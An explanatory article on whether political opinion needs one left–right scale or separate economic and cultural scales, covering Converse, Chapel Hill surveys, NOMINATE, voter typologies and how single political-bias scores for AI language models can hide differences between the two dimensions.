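# Economic and Cultural Left–Right Scales, and What a Single Political Bias Score Hides

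## What the economic and cultural scales measure

A left–right scale is a line along which political scientists arrange people or parties by their political opinions. The terms "left" and "right" come from the French Estates General of 1789, where supporters of reform sat on the left and opponents on the right. Researchers now place AI language models on the same kind of line by asking them political questions, and often report the result as one number. Political scientists have long disagreed about whether one line is enough, and some want at least two, one for economic questions and one for cultural questions.

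In most countries, a voter who wants higher taxes on the rich and less immigration is left-wing on taxes and right-wing on immigration. A researcher who averages the two views would place her in the middle, beside a voter who would leave both taxes and immigration roughly where they are, even though the two voters disagree on both questions. She would be on the left if the researcher counted only taxes, and on the right if the researcher counted only immigration. How much this matters depends on how many such voters there are and how well one political opinion predicts another.

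### Ideology and constraint

That predictability is usually called constraint. Constraint is how well an observer could predict a person's other opinions from one of them. In *The nature of belief systems in mass publics*, Converse (1964) gives the example of someone who opposes expanding Social Security, the American state pension scheme. That person is probably a conservative, and probably also opposes nationalising private industry, federal aid to education and a steeply progressive income tax. Converse called a set of ideas and attitudes held together by some form of constraint a "belief system", because he thought careless use had muddled the word "ideology". Most writers still say "ideology" and mean much the same thing.

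Logic explains little of why political opinions go together. Nobody can consistently want higher government spending, lower revenue and a healthier budget balance, yet Converse reported that the Americans who favoured more welfare services tended to be the ones most insistent on tax cuts. Converse thought the main sources of constraint were social. A small number of people assemble opinions into packages, and everyone else learns which opinions go together, often without learning why. The packages also change over time. The American temperance movement, which by the 1960s seemed a natural partner of the small-town Republican right, had important allies on the urban left some eighty years earlier. So a voter who wants higher taxes on the rich and less immigration has combined opinions from two packages without making an error of reasoning.

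Constraint can be stronger in one group than in another. Converse compared candidates for the US Congress in 1958 with a national sample of the electorate on four domestic issues: employment, federal aid to education, federal housing and fair employment practices. The average association between pairs of answers was 0.53 among the candidates and 0.23 among the public, where 0 means that one answer doesn't help predict another. Three of the four issues concern the government's economic role, so ordinary Americans' opinions were only loosely related even on a mostly economic set of questions that didn't cover religion or sexual morality.

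### The two scales

The economic scale covers redistribution, taxes, welfare and the state's role in the economy. The Chapel Hill Expert Survey (CHES), which asks political scientists to place European parties, runs the scale from 0 (extreme left) to 10 (extreme right). Its *2019 CHES codebook* classes a party as economically left if it wants government to play an active role in the economy, and as economically right if it wants that role reduced.

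Surveys of voters get at the same thing one statement at a time. Rovny and Marks, in *Issues and Dimensions in Public Opinion*, sorted eleven statements from the 2009 European Election Study, a survey of voters across the European Union, into four economic ones and seven socio-cultural ones. The economic statements include these:

- "Income and wealth should be redistributed towards ordinary people"
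- "Major public services and industries ought to be in state ownership"
- "Private enterprise is the best way to solve [country]'s economic problems"

Agreeing with the statements on redistribution and state ownership is the left-wing answer, while agreeing with the one on private enterprise is the right-wing answer. Researchers therefore reverse the scoring of some items before combining them. Mixing the two kinds of statement is useful because some respondents agree with nearly anything, and they would look like committed partisans if agreement counted toward the same side on every item.

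The cultural scale covers matters such as sexual morality, gender roles, immigration, religion and national identity. Some studies call it "social". From the same survey:

- "Same-sex marriages should be prohibited by law"
- "Women should be free to decide on matters of abortion"
- "Immigration to [country] should be decreased significantly"

Agreeing with the cultural statements on marriage and immigration counts as right-wing, while agreeing with those on abortion counts as left-wing. The division between the economic and cultural scales is a convention, and immigration doesn't fit neatly on either side. A voter may want less immigration because she worries about national identity or about wages, but the survey classifies her answer as cultural in both cases.

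### Four quadrants

Plotting the economic scale from left to right and the cultural scale from bottom to top, with the cultural right at the top, gives four quadrants. People in the lower left are on the left on both scales, and people in the upper right are on the right on both. These positions are consistent in the sense that both opinions fall on the same side. The other two quadrants are mixed. The upper left contains people who are economically left and culturally right, whom political scientists often call populists. The voter who supports taxes and immigration limits belongs there. The lower right contains libertarians, who are economically right and culturally left.

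"Populist" here refers to a combination of policy views, not to hostility to elites, which the Chapel Hill survey measures with separate questions.

Real parties occupy the mixed quadrants. *The 2024 Chapel Hill Expert Survey on political party positioning in Europe* (Rovny, Polk and colleagues, 2025) notes that Germany's Bündnis Sahra Wagenknecht, which split from an established left party, can be understood as far left with far-right cultural positions. It also finds that Europe's radical right parties have spread out along the economic scale. France's Rassemblement National takes vaguely centre-left economic positions, while Spain's Vox is economically right-wing. Rovny and colleagues concede that the "rightness" of this party family is questionable compared with its clear position on cultural matters. The everyday label "far right" therefore often describes a party's cultural position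 but gives very little information about its economic one.

### Three vertical axes that pass for one

Researchers mostly agree on what the horizontal, economic axis measures. The vertical, cultural axis has at least three versions, and many authors switch between them without saying so.

Besides the cultural left–right scale just described, there is GAL–TAN, which researchers use to study European parties. It comes from *Does Left/Right structure party positions on European integration* (Hooghe, Marks and Wilson, 2002) and runs from Green/Alternative/Libertarian to Traditional/Authoritarian/Nationalist. The names are deliberately composite because they have to cover conflicts that differ between countries. In *Party Competition and European Integration in the East and West* (2006), Marks, Hooghe and colleagues explain that the non-economic conflict is about the environment in some countries,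 religion against secularism in others, and immigration and the defence of the national community in others.

The libertarian–authoritarian axis is narrower and concerns how far authority should limit what people do. The polling site What Scotland Thinks documents a British version that combines answers to six statements about respect for traditional British values, stiffer sentences, the death penalty, obedience in schools, obeying the law even when it is wrong, and censorship of films and magazines. None of the statements is about immigration, religion or the environment.

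Support for a government ban on private cars in city centres to protect the climate belongs towards the green end of GAL–TAN. On a libertarian–authoritarian axis it leans, if anything, towards authority, because the ban restricts a personal choice. It has no obvious place on the cultural scale, because it does not concern sexual morality, gender, religion or the nation. A researcher who treats the three axes as interchangeable will miss these differences.

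The questions experts answer can be narrower than the name of the axis suggests. Marks and colleagues note in a footnote that their GAL–TAN question emphasises the libertarian and authoritarian elements over the green and nationalist ones. The 2019 Chapel Hill question similarly covers personal freedoms such as abortion rights, divorce and same-sex marriage, while separate questions cover immigration, nationalism and the environment. For the 2017 round, the *Chapel Hill Expert Survey 2017 Codebook* (Bakker, Hooghe and colleagues, 2018) lists two versions, one on freedoms and rights and one on the full dimension from green to nationalist. A party that accepts same-sex marriage and wants to close the borders could score near the libertarian end on the first version and much closer to TAN on the second.

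### Where the two-axis map comes from

The British psychologist Hans Eysenck proposed a two-axis political map based on survey evidence in *The Psychology of Politics* (1954). He asked people how far they agreed with political statements taken from newspapers and tracts, then ran the answers through factor analysis, a technique that looks for a few underlying dimensions behind many related answers. This produced two dimensions, radicalism and tender-mindedness. Radicalism was recognisably the old left–right line. People who scored high on tender-mindedness favoured pacifism and racial equality, but also religious education and restrictions on abortion. Those views count in opposite directions on a modern cultural scale, so Eysenck's second axis is at best loosely related to GAL–TAN. Critics added that factor analysis will produce a second dimension whether or not it corresponds to anything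 in people's minds.

The American libertarian activist David Nolan had a more partisan purpose. He devised a chart in 1969, and published it in 1971, on the theory that people differ politically mainly in how much government control they accept. One axis measures economic freedom and the other personal freedom, each from 0 to 100 percent. The left wants much personal freedom and less economic freedom, the right wants the reverse, and libertarians want a great deal of both. Left and right sit in opposite corners, so the usual line between them runs diagonally. Gun control doesn't fit this scheme well, because on that issue the American left wants more government intervention in personal life and the right wants less.

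The Political Compass website, which the journalist Wayne Brittenden launched in December 2000, brought the two-axis map to a mass audience. Its quiz, the Political Compass Test, has 62 statements and returns an economic and a social coordinate. Unlike Nolan's chart, the Compass puts "left" and "right" on the horizontal axis and uses them for economics alone. The vertical axis runs from libertarian at the bottom to authoritarian at the top. Language-model researchers have used the quiz widely, which is one reason why their literature so often uses a libertarian–authoritarian score in place of a cultural one.

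### Correlation

Whether people need one scale or two depends largely on the correlation between their economic and cultural scores, a number between −1 and 1 that summarises how closely the two move together. The calculation multiplies how far above or below average each person is on one scale by the same figure for the other scale, then averages these products over everyone. Dividing by the spread (the standard deviation) of each scale keeps the result between −1 and 1. At 1, the economic score predicts the cultural score perfectly, with high scores on one scale going with high scores on the other. At −1, the prediction is also perfect, but high scores on one go with low scores on the other. At 0, the economic score doesn't help predict the cultural score, at least with a straight line.

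Marks and colleagues chart parties rather than voters, with the economic right at 10 on one axis and GAL at 10 on the other. Across 98 parties in Western Europe, the correlation between the two scores was −0.64, so parties further to the economic right tended to be closer to TAN. If TAN were at 10 instead, the same parties would give +0.64, so readers need to know which way each scale points to interpret the sign. Across 73 parties in Central and Eastern Europe, with the original scoring, the correlation was +0.45. The more market-friendly parties there tended towards GAL, and 50 of the 73 were in one of the two mixed quadrants.

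The square of a correlation gives the share of variation that the two scales have in common. For Western Europe, the correlation is 0.64 and its square is about 0.41, so economic position accounts for roughly two fifths of the variation in parties' cultural position. That is a strong relationship by the standards of social science, but 17 of the 98 Western parties were still outside the two consistent quadrants.

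### Giving a language model a position

A language model's measured political position is a summary of its output, and the model can have one whether or not it has anything like convictions. A researcher shows the model statements like those quoted above and records whether it agrees, or gives it a writing task, such as a short essay on rent control, and has human readers or another program code the text as left, right or neutral. Averaging the codes gives a score, and the score's distance and direction from the midpoint of the scale is the model's lean. An average over economic and cultural answers together is an aggregate score. What a researcher can ask depends on the kind of model. A base model has been trained only to continue text, so it may follow a bare statement about taxes with more survey questions or part of a newspaper column, and the researcher has to phrase the prompt so that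 an answer is the likely continuation. An instruction-tuned model has been further trained to follow requests, so it will usually respond to the question, although it may decline to take a side. Most people only use instruction-tuned models, in chatbots, but testing a base model alongside the version tuned from it lets researchers see whether a lean existed before the tuning.

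## The case for a single left–right scale

If people's economic and cultural opinions are correlated closely enough, a second score adds little, and a single scale is better because it is simpler. Most of the evidence for this view comes from the United States, where legislators' votes fall almost entirely along one left–right scale and voters' opinions have come to follow a similar pattern.

### Roll-call votes in Congress

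In the early 1980s, the political scientists Keith Poole and Howard Rosenthal developed NOMINATE, a method for placing members of Congress on a map using only their roll-call votes, the public record of yeas and nays. The method does not use the content of bills or members' party affiliations.

Poole and Rosenthal assumed that every member has an ideal point, the spot on the map that he or she likes best. The two possible outcomes of a roll call, passage and defeat, also have spots on the map. Members like an outcome less the further it is from their ideal point, with the decline following a bell-shaped curve. The model adds random error, so members usually, but not always, vote for the nearer outcome. Suppose that, on a line from −1 (liberal) to 1 (conservative), passing a bill would put policy at −0.2 and defeating it would leave policy at 0.6. The midpoint is 0.2, so members to the left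 of it will probably vote yea and members to the right will probably vote nay.

Nobody knows these positions in advance, so the computer starts with rough guesses. It calculates how probable the actual votes would be if those guesses were right, then adjusts the positions of members and outcomes until no further change makes the votes more probable. Members who nearly always vote together end up close together.

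The method gets about 83 percent of votes right with one dimension and 85 percent with two. The first dimension is the liberal–conservative line, mostly on economic matters. The second reflects the issues that divided the parties internally at the time, including slavery, the silver currency, civil rights and, more recently, guns and abortion. When the House voted in 1991 on a waiting period for handgun purchases, socially conservative Democrats joined most Republicans against it, and socially liberal Republicans joined most Democrats in favour. Such splits have since become uncommon, and Poole found in 2017 that a one-dimensional model had fitted congressional votes best since 1987.

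The two-point gain somewhat understates the second dimension because it is averaged over a very large number of votes, and only a minority of them are cross-cutting. The 83 percent is also hard to interpret without a baseline, since always guessing the winning side would be right more than half the time. But these are minor objections, and one line clearly describes how Congress now votes.

A single line may describe members' votes better than their opinions. Party leaders strongly influence which bills reach the floor, and they press members to vote with the party. A Democrat who wants higher taxes and tighter abortion laws may side with the party on both. Poole and Rosenthal noticed that votes in other legislatures can also be described with only a few dimensions, usually two, and suggested that the need to form majorities keeps the number down. If they are right, the single line is partly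 a product of how legislatures work, and it could still take two dimensions to describe the opinions of ordinary voters, who don't have to form majorities.

### Party packages and the voters who follow them

Defenders of the single scale reply that voters have followed the politicians. In 2002, Geoffrey Layman and Thomas Carsey called this process "conflict extension". They argued that the American parties kept fighting over economic issues such as welfare when they began fighting over cultural issues such as abortion. An older expectation was that the new conflict would replace the old one. Voters who noticed that the parties now disagreed on both kinds of issue either brought their other opinions into line with their party's or changed party. This fits Converse's account of packages, with each package now covering more issues.

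The Republican Party added opposition to abortion to its national platform in 1980. Using the American National Election Studies, a long-running academic survey, Abramowitz (2021) found in *Peak Polarization?* that Americans' views on abortion were still only very weakly related to their party in 1984, but clearly divided Democrats from Republicans by 2020. Other measures followed the same trend. The correlation between party and describing oneself as liberal or conservative rose from 0.36 in 1984 to 0.68 in 2020, so the variation they share (the square of the correlation) rose from about 13 percent to about 46 percent. (Abramowitz calls this "almost five times" stronger, but the squares give about three and a half.) Opinions on the government's role in health insurance and jobs correlated with party and ideology at 0.14 to 0.24 in 1984 and at 0.52 to 0.56 in 2020.

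The 2020 survey had enough questions for a fuller test, so Abramowitz built six scales, covering social welfare, cultural issues, racial justice, immigration, gun control and climate change. Every pair was positively correlated, from 0.48 for gun control and cultural issues to 0.76 for racial justice and social welfare. Abramowitz then ran a principal component analysis on the six scales and people's own ideological labels. This method finds the weighted sum of the measures that captures the most variation in them. That sum, the first component, accounted for 67 percent of the variation in the seven measures, and no second component was strong enough to keep. On the resulting scale, 85 percent of Democrats were left of centre and 86 percent of Republicans were right of centre. Among the most politically active voters, both figures were 95 percent.

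Abramowitz placed respondents who hadn't thought about an issue in the middle of the scale, which made this result harder to get, because dropping them would have made the public look more consistent. Other choices made it easier. Abramowitz defined the liberal and conservative positions on each issue as those held by most Democratic and most Republican leaders, and left out issues on which the parties don't clearly differ, such as trade and tariffs. Voters who depart from the parties' usual sets of positions are most likely to do so on those issues. Only one of the six scales, social welfare, is plainly economic, so the analysis is a better test of whether cultural opinions correlate with each other than of whether they correlate with economic ones. The single component also leaves a third of the variation unexplained.

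Hare, Highton and Jones (2021), in *The Space of American Public Opinion*, used a method that doesn't require deciding beforehand which answers are liberal. They took three surveys, with 80, 12 and 58 policy questions, and rescaled every answer to run from 0 to 1. They then measured the disagreement between each pair of respondents as the sum of the squared differences between their answers. If one person gives the most left-wing answer on taxes and the most right-wing on immigration, and another does the reverse, an average would put both in the middle, but their disagreement is 1² + 1² = 2, the largest possible on two questions. Hare and colleagues then had a computer arrange the respondents so that people who disagreed more were further apart, first along a line, then on a plane, then in more dimensions.

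Hare and colleagues found that two or three dimensions were useful for describing who disagreed with whom, and that further ones improved the fit very little. One dimension was nearly enough to predict presidential votes among people with low or medium political knowledge, and entirely enough among the most knowledgeable. Ten questions drawn at random from the 80 usually predicted votes almost as well as the full set. Hare and colleagues conclude that one scale is a good approximation for American voters because the economic and cultural domains are "so tightly intertwined", but that the two remain distinct and researchers can still recover both. Among the most knowledgeable voters, belief in economic equality and belief in traditional morality each lined up well with the map, but in directions 61 degrees apart, where 90 degrees would mean no relationship.

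A single left–right scale does predict presidential votes well, but presidential elections are an easy test. A voter with separate sets of economic and cultural opinions still has to choose between two main candidates. Since each candidate represents a party's positions on both, the scale that best separates the two camps will predict most votes even if many people's opinions fit it poorly.

The packages of economic and cultural positions differ from place to place and are fairly recent. In Central and Eastern Europe, as the party data in the previous section showed, market-friendly parties tended to be culturally liberal, so a scale running from the American left to the American right would sort them badly.

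### A common psychology

Party leaders could bundle almost any opinions together, so bundling alone doesn't explain why the cultural right has so often been the economic right too. Some psychologists think the reason lies in personality. Theodor Adorno and three co-authors argued in *The Authoritarian Personality* (1950) that deference to authority, conventional morality and hostility to outsiders belong to one syndrome, and they expected right-wing economic views to accompany it. John Jost and colleagues gave the idea its best-known modern form in 2003. They described conservatism as a combination of resistance to change and acceptance of inequality, and argued that it appeals most to people with strong needs for security and certainty. The existing distribution of wealth and the traditional family are both part of the familiar order, so someone who finds uncertainty hard to bear has a motive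 to defend both. If that is true, the two scales measure the same underlying trait, and people's positions on them would be correlated even if parties didn't bundle the opinions together.

The theory predicts that people with a high need for cognitive closure, which psychologists measure as a wish for firm answers and a dislike of ambiguity, will be further right on both scales. Stanley Feldman and Christopher Johnston tested this in 2014 on nationally representative American data. They found that a high need for closure went with cultural conservatism but also with economic liberalism, according to In-Mind's *Political ideology is more than just “liberal” and “conservative”*.

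That is awkward for the theory, though not very surprising. A welfare state protects people against losing their income, so someone who craves security might well want both traditional morality and a generous pension. The same need would then push people towards the populist quadrant rather than simply left or right. On a single scale the two effects would partly cancel, and a researcher could wrongly conclude that the need for closure has little to do with politics. At least on this trait, the theory holds up for cultural conservatism, but it doesn't justify combining cultural and economic conservatism.

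### One number in an AI audit

An auditor of language models might accept all these objections and still want one number. With one number, the auditor can rank models and see whether a new version has shifted left or right, and readers with no training in political science can understand the result. There is also demand for such a number. Fortune (2025) describes how AI companies have to deal with the Trump administration's procurement rules and with complaints of bias that can turn into serious business risks.

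The most obvious use of a single scale is to rank models. Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) compares 24 models by how slanted Americans found their answers. In the study, 10,007 people compared the models' anonymised answers head to head on 30 political topics. Google's Gemini models were rated the most neutral and OpenAI's the most slanted, and both Democrats and Republicans thought nearly all the models favoured Democratic views. According to a Stanford Graduate School of Business account of the research, people saw nearly all the models as left-leaning on 18 of the 30 questions. An overall ranking does not separate those questions from the other 12.

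A single scale works best when a question has only two sides. In the Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), a Princeton team asked whether ChatGPT gives different political information to different people. In the last days before the November 2026 midterms, it recruited 160 American users in five states with competitive Senate races (Texas, Ohio, Michigan, Iowa and Maine). A browser extension sent the same questions through each person's account, twice with ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations on and twice with it off. The questions covered candidates' positions, the administration's record, local election news and whom to vote for. Two AI judges, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, rated every answer from −3 (favours Democrats) to +3 (favours Republicans) and were not told which answers had drawn on memory.

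The team asked everything twice in each setting because ChatGPT rarely gives the same answer twice. This let them subtract ordinary variation from the effect of memory. The remaining effect was small. Answers with and without memory differed by about 0.1 points more on the seven-point scale than two answers without memory did. On average, memory moved answers towards the user's own party by a tenth of a standard deviation. Only 2 of 576 voting-advice answers made an outright recommendation. These results are preliminary.

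The −3 to +3 scale suits this audit because the users were choosing between parties and the team compared answers to the same question. But the scale measures party advantage, not ideology. An answer could score −1 for dwelling on a Democrat's plan for drug prices or for dwelling on the same candidate's defence of abortion rights. Even in this audit, a single average for the model would have hidden the main finding, because the average does not change if memory moves the answers Democrats receive to the left and the answers Republicans receive equally far to the right.

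Germany has more parties, so reducing a model's answers to one number takes more steps. Exler, Schutera and colleagues (2025), in *Large Means Left*, gave several open models the 38 statements of the Wahl-O-Mat, a public voting-advice quiz that compares users' answers with the parties' official positions. They coded "yes" as 0, "neutral" as 1 and "no" as 2. For each statement, a model and a party score 1 − ½|A − B|, where A and B are their codes, which gives 1 for the same answer, ½ if only one of them is neutral and 0 for opposite answers. The average over all 38 statements is the model's agreement with that party. For example, a model that gives the same answer as a party on 20 statements, the opposite answer on 8, and differs on the other 10 because one of them is neutral would score (20 + 5) / 38, or about 0.66.

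Exler and colleagues then imagined a parliament in which each party won seats according to its agreement with the model. They gave the parties values in the order in which they sit in the Bundestag:

| Party | Value |
|---|---|
| Die Linke | −1 |
| SPD | −0.5 |
| Greens | 0 |
| CDU/CSU | 0.5 |
| AfD | 1 |

The model's score is the average of these values, weighted by seats. If the imaginary parliament gave 24 percent of its seats to each of the first three parties, 16 percent to the CDU/CSU and 12 percent to the AfD, the score would be −0.24 − 0.12 + 0 + 0.08 + 0.12 = −0.16, or 16 percent left of centre. All the tested models scored left of centre. Those with 7 or 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) averaged 9 percent, those with 32 billion averaged 14 percent, and the larger ones averaged 22 percent.

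This result would be hard to state so briefly with two scores per model. But a score in the middle of the scale can be misleading. Exler and colleagues describe the Greens as centre-left and libertarian, yet the seating order puts them at 0, so a model that gave every seat to the Greens would count as perfectly centrist. So would a model that split its seats equally between Die Linke and the AfD. The score can also change when the parliament changes, even if the model's answers stay the same.

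The Washington Post took a different approach in June 2026 and counted arguments. It put political questions to six chatbots and recorded whether each answer presented left-leaning arguments, right-leaning arguments or both. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* gives the share of answers that contained only left-leaning arguments:

| Model | Left-leaning arguments only |
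|---|---|
| OpenAI GPT-5.5 | 80% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 70% |
| Gab Arya | 50% |
| Anthropic Claude Opus 4.8 | 43% |
| xAI Grok 4.3 | 40% |
| Google Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7% |

The table is easy to read, and its result for Arya is surprising because Gab advertises the model as built on conservative principles. But the percentages combine answers on topics ranging from taxes on the wealthy and public health insurance to the death penalty and trans rights. Grok gave one-sided left-leaning answers more often than one-sided right-leaning ones, but it took an exclusively right-leaning position on trans rights, which the 40% figure doesn't show. The Decoder also doubts that "left" and "right" always fit, because the right-leaning position on some of the topics conflicts with scientific consensus.

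A ranking can mislead more systematically if the models differ mainly on one of the two scales. *Political Alignment in Large Language Models* (Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues, 2026) found that closed models scored markedly higher on cultural progressivism than open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. An aggregate score would show that difference as a general lean to the left. The paper concluded that single-axis audits are insufficient. The practical case for a single scale is stronger when each model's two scores are similar, because combining them loses little.

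### Lean and even-handedness

The AI companies' own bias evaluations also produce a headline number. In Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025), that number measures even-handedness, though it is easy to mistake for a position on the left–right scale. Anthropic wrote 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics. Each pair approaches the same topic from opposite sides, such as the Democratic and the Republican approach to healthcare. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then graded whether the tested model had helped equally well with both. A model scores badly if it writes three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other. Separate scores record how often the model mentions opposing views and how often it refuses.

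Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97 percent for even-handedness, Grok 4 96, Claude Opus 4.1 95, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94, GPT-5 89 and Llama 4 66. The grader's verdicts matched GPT-5's on 92 percent of the pairs both judged. The two graders disagreed most about Llama 4. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* attributes this partly to GPT-5 sometimes passing a pair in which one response sounded helpful but didn't do what the user had asked.

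These percentages don't show which side a model favours. A score of 66 means only that the model often treated the two sides unequally. A lean near zero doesn't guarantee equal treatment either. Suppose a model's help on taxes earns 9 out of 10 for the left-wing request and 5 for the right-wing one, while on abortion it earns 5 for the left-wing request and 9 for the right-wing one. The differences, +4 and −4, average to zero, so the model seems to have no lean even though it treated the two sides unequally both times. Anthropic's grader judges each pair as a whole and doesn't subtract marks, but it could reasonably fail both pairs.

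The reverse can also happen. A model could write equally good essays for and against a wealth tax but favour the tax every time a user asks its opinion. It would look even-handed on the essays and left-wing on a questionnaire. Grok may be a real example. It scored 96 percent for even-handedness in Anthropic's test and gave one-sided left-leaning answers to 40 percent of the Post's questions. However, the Post tested a later version on a different task.

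OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes another score that doesn't show whether a model leans left or right. OpenAI wrote about 500 prompts, five for each of 100 topics, with wording that ranged from emotionally charged liberal through neutral to emotionally charged conservative. A grading model checked the responses for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, presenting political opinions as the model's own, covering only one side, and refusing without good reason. It then combined the results into one score from 0 to 1, where lower is better. OpenAI's older models o3 and GPT-4o had worst-case scores of 0.138 and 0.107, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30 percent lower than their predecessors.

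The five faults that OpenAI calls "axes" are ways of being biased, not dimensions of economic or cultural policy. The score rises whether an answer amplifies an angry liberal's view of the border or an angry conservative's. OpenAI had to split the results by type of prompt to find a political direction, and it found that strongly charged liberal prompts reduced its models' objectivity more than strongly charged conservative ones did.

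## The case for separate economic and cultural scales

Carmines, Ensley and Wagner (2016), in *Ideological Heterogeneity and the Rise of Donald Trump*, base their case for two scales on a difference between American politicians and voters. They accept that party leaders compete along a single left–right line that now includes cultural as well as economic disputes. But they argue that the general public's opinions still vary along two related but separate dimensions.

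These correspond to the economic and cultural scales, except that racial questions fall mostly on the economic side, because Carmines and colleagues think many of them are about who gets what.

### Sorting voters into five groups

In a chapter of *The State of the Parties* (2014), edited by Green, Coffey and Cohen, Carmines and colleagues describe how they sorted policy questions from the American National Election Studies (ANES) between 1972 and 2012 into an economic and a cultural scale. They filled in missing answers with statistical estimates and ran a confirmatory factor analysis, in which the researcher decides beforehand which questions belong to which scale. The analysis then estimates how strongly each question reflects its scale and where each respondent stands. The correlation between the two scales was free to take any value, but it never rose above 0.5 in any survey, which means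 the scales shared at most a quarter of their variation.

Each scale has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Anyone within half a standard deviation of the centre of the map counts as a moderate. For everyone else only the signs matter. A respondent at +1.2 on the economic scale and −0.8 on the cultural one is to the right of the average on economics and to the left of it on culture, and so is a libertarian. The 2012 survey gave these results:

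| Group | Share of electorate | Turnout | Voted Republican | Voted Democratic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liberals | 19% | 80% | 5% | 95% |
| Conservatives | 27% | 83% | 86% | 14% |
| Moderates | 21% | 65% | 32% | 68% |
| Libertarians | 22% | 79% | 56% | 44% |
| Populists | 11% | 61% | 27% | 73% |

Liberals and conservatives, whose views match one party's whole programme, made up 46 percent of the electorate. Libertarians and populists, whose views mix the two parties' programmes, made up a third. Libertarians split their votes fairly evenly between the parties, while populists mostly voted Democratic.

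Populists also had the lowest turnout. Education may explain more of this than their being pulled towards both parties, since libertarians are pulled both ways too and voted about as often as liberals. Ensley and Morris (2025), in *Factions and Parties in a Polarized Era*, grouped ANES respondents from 1992 to 2024 by a different method and found that 46 percent of their libertarians had a college degree, compared with about 20 percent in the two groups that most resemble populists.

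The sorting rule favours the two-scale argument because it counts a voter at +1.5 on economics and −0.1 on culture as a libertarian just as much as one at +1.5 and −1.5. Some voters will also land in the mixed quadrants at almost any correlation. If both sets of scores follow bell curves centred on zero, the share of people with opposite signs is arccos(*r*)/π, where *r* is the correlation. That share is a half when *r* is 0, a third when *r* is 0.5, and a tenth when *r* is 0.95. So having a third of voters in the mixed groups does not mean that a third have strongly mixed opinions. The low correlation is better evidence for two scales than the size of these groups.

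### Populists and the 2016 primaries

In 2012 populists supplied 5 percent of the votes for Mitt Romney, the Republican candidate, so a Republican strategist had little reason to court them. Carmines and colleagues calculated each group's share of a party's votes by multiplying its size, turnout and loyalty, then dividing by the total for all five groups. For populists, 0.11 × 0.61 × 0.27 is about 0.018, out of a total of about 0.36. Conservatives supplied 54 percent of Romney's votes and libertarians 28 percent.

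Populists already agreed with much of what Donald Trump would later say. In the 2008 ANES, 87 percent of white populists wanted the government to discourage companies from outsourcing, compared with 66 percent of white conservatives. They were also the group most likely to think immigration takes away jobs, at 59 percent. Yet 55 percent of them identified as Democrats and only 27 percent as Republicans.

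Carmines and colleagues used an ANES pilot survey from the 2016 primaries to estimate which Republicans preferred Trump. A populist Republican had a 42 percent probability of supporting him, 10 points higher than the next group, and populists remained significantly more likely to support him after controls for partisanship and racial resentment. On a single scale, populists would have looked like the party's centrists, and an analyst might have expected them to want a centrist candidate.

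The pilot survey was poorly suited to finding populists because it had only three cultural policy questions, on equal pay for women, birth control and businesses that refuse to serve same-sex couples. Carmines and colleagues therefore added respondents' ratings of feminists, transgender people and gay people, so their cultural scale for 2016 partly measures dislike of groups rather than opinions on policy.

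Populists were also too few to decide the nomination by themselves. If Republican primary voters had the same makeup as Romney's voters, about 5 percent were populists, and the 42 percent of populists who supported Trump made up about 2 percent of the primary electorate. The 30 percent of conservatives who supported him made up about 16 percent. The two-scale map is good at identifying which Republicans liked Trump most, but much worse at explaining how he won.

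### Why strong mixed views look moderate

Averaging economic and cultural scores puts even a voter who very strongly favors both higher taxes and less immigration in the middle. Someone at −2 on the economic scale and +2 on the cultural one averages 0, and so does someone at +2 and −2.

Survey respondents average their own economic and cultural views when they place themselves on a single scale. On the ANES liberal–conservative scale, libertarians, populists and moderates all place themselves in the middle on average, according to the chapter in *The State of the Parties*.

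Ensley and Morris found the same pattern in newer data. They used latent class analysis, which groups people who give similar answers without first placing them on scales, and settled on six groups. Three of these had average self-placements close to 4, the "moderate" point on a seven-point scale where higher numbers are more conservative. Their opinions on policy, in standard deviations from the average with positive numbers to the right, were quite different:

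| Group | Self-placement | Economic scale | Cultural scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Libertarians | 4.5 | +0.7 | −0.3 |
| Nationalists | 4.2 | −0.5 | +0.1 |
| Racial liberals | 4.0 | −0.4 | +0.2 |

Nationalists and racial liberals have similar economic views but disagree about race and immigration. These two groups and the libertarians, none of whom fit either party's programme, made up 50 percent of the electorate in 2024. That is down from 69 percent in 1992, as defenders of the single scale would expect, but it is still a large share. However, the cultural averages in the table are fairly small, and the typical member of these groups has much milder views than the voter at −2 and +2.

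A middle score can also come about in other ways. Some people hold moderate views on nearly everything, and others answer a survey carelessly, so their left-wing and right-wing answers cancel out at random. A researcher who has only one score per person can't distinguish either group from voters with strong mixed views. Separate economic and cultural scores let the researcher identify those voters, but not tell careless respondents from moderates.

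Pacific Standard's *The Radical Political Center That Somehow Never Rises* points out that many supposed moderates are moderate on one dimension and extreme on the other. Political commentators who predict the rise of a centrist party tend to overlook this. A candidate who attracts social moderates with a relaxed position on abortion still has to say something about taxes, and will then lose either the voters who want much higher taxes or those who want much lower ones.

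Ross Perot, who won about 19 percent of the vote as an independent in the 1992 presidential election, campaigned against the national debt and supported abortion rights. Carmines and colleagues estimated that a typical libertarian had a 36 percent chance of voting for him, about 10 points more than a typical moderate and 15 more than a typical populist. Libertarians and populists both call themselves moderate, but they hold opposite positions on both scales, and libertarians were Perot's strongest group while populists were among his weakest.

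### Traits that predict one scale but not the other

Feldman and Johnston (2014), in *Understanding the determinants of political ideology*, argue that different kinds of people end up on the right of the economic and cultural scales. If they are right, researchers would need both scales even if the two were fairly closely correlated.

Feldman and Johnston began with a factor analysis of Americans' opinions on domestic policy, which can show whether one dimension is enough. If it is, then among people with the same overall left–right score, an answer about abortion should not help predict an answer about gay rights. If these people's cultural answers still correlate with each other, and so do their economic answers, one dimension is not enough. Feldman and Johnston concluded that at least two dimensions, one economic and one social, are needed to account for domestic policy preferences. This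 conclusion does not extend to foreign policy.

They then ran a latent class analysis on the 2000 ANES. According to Ensley and Morris's summary, the analysis produced six groups, and only about 40 percent of respondents were in the consistently liberal or consistently conservative ones. Carmines and colleagues found a close figure, 46 percent, in 2012 with a different sorting rule.

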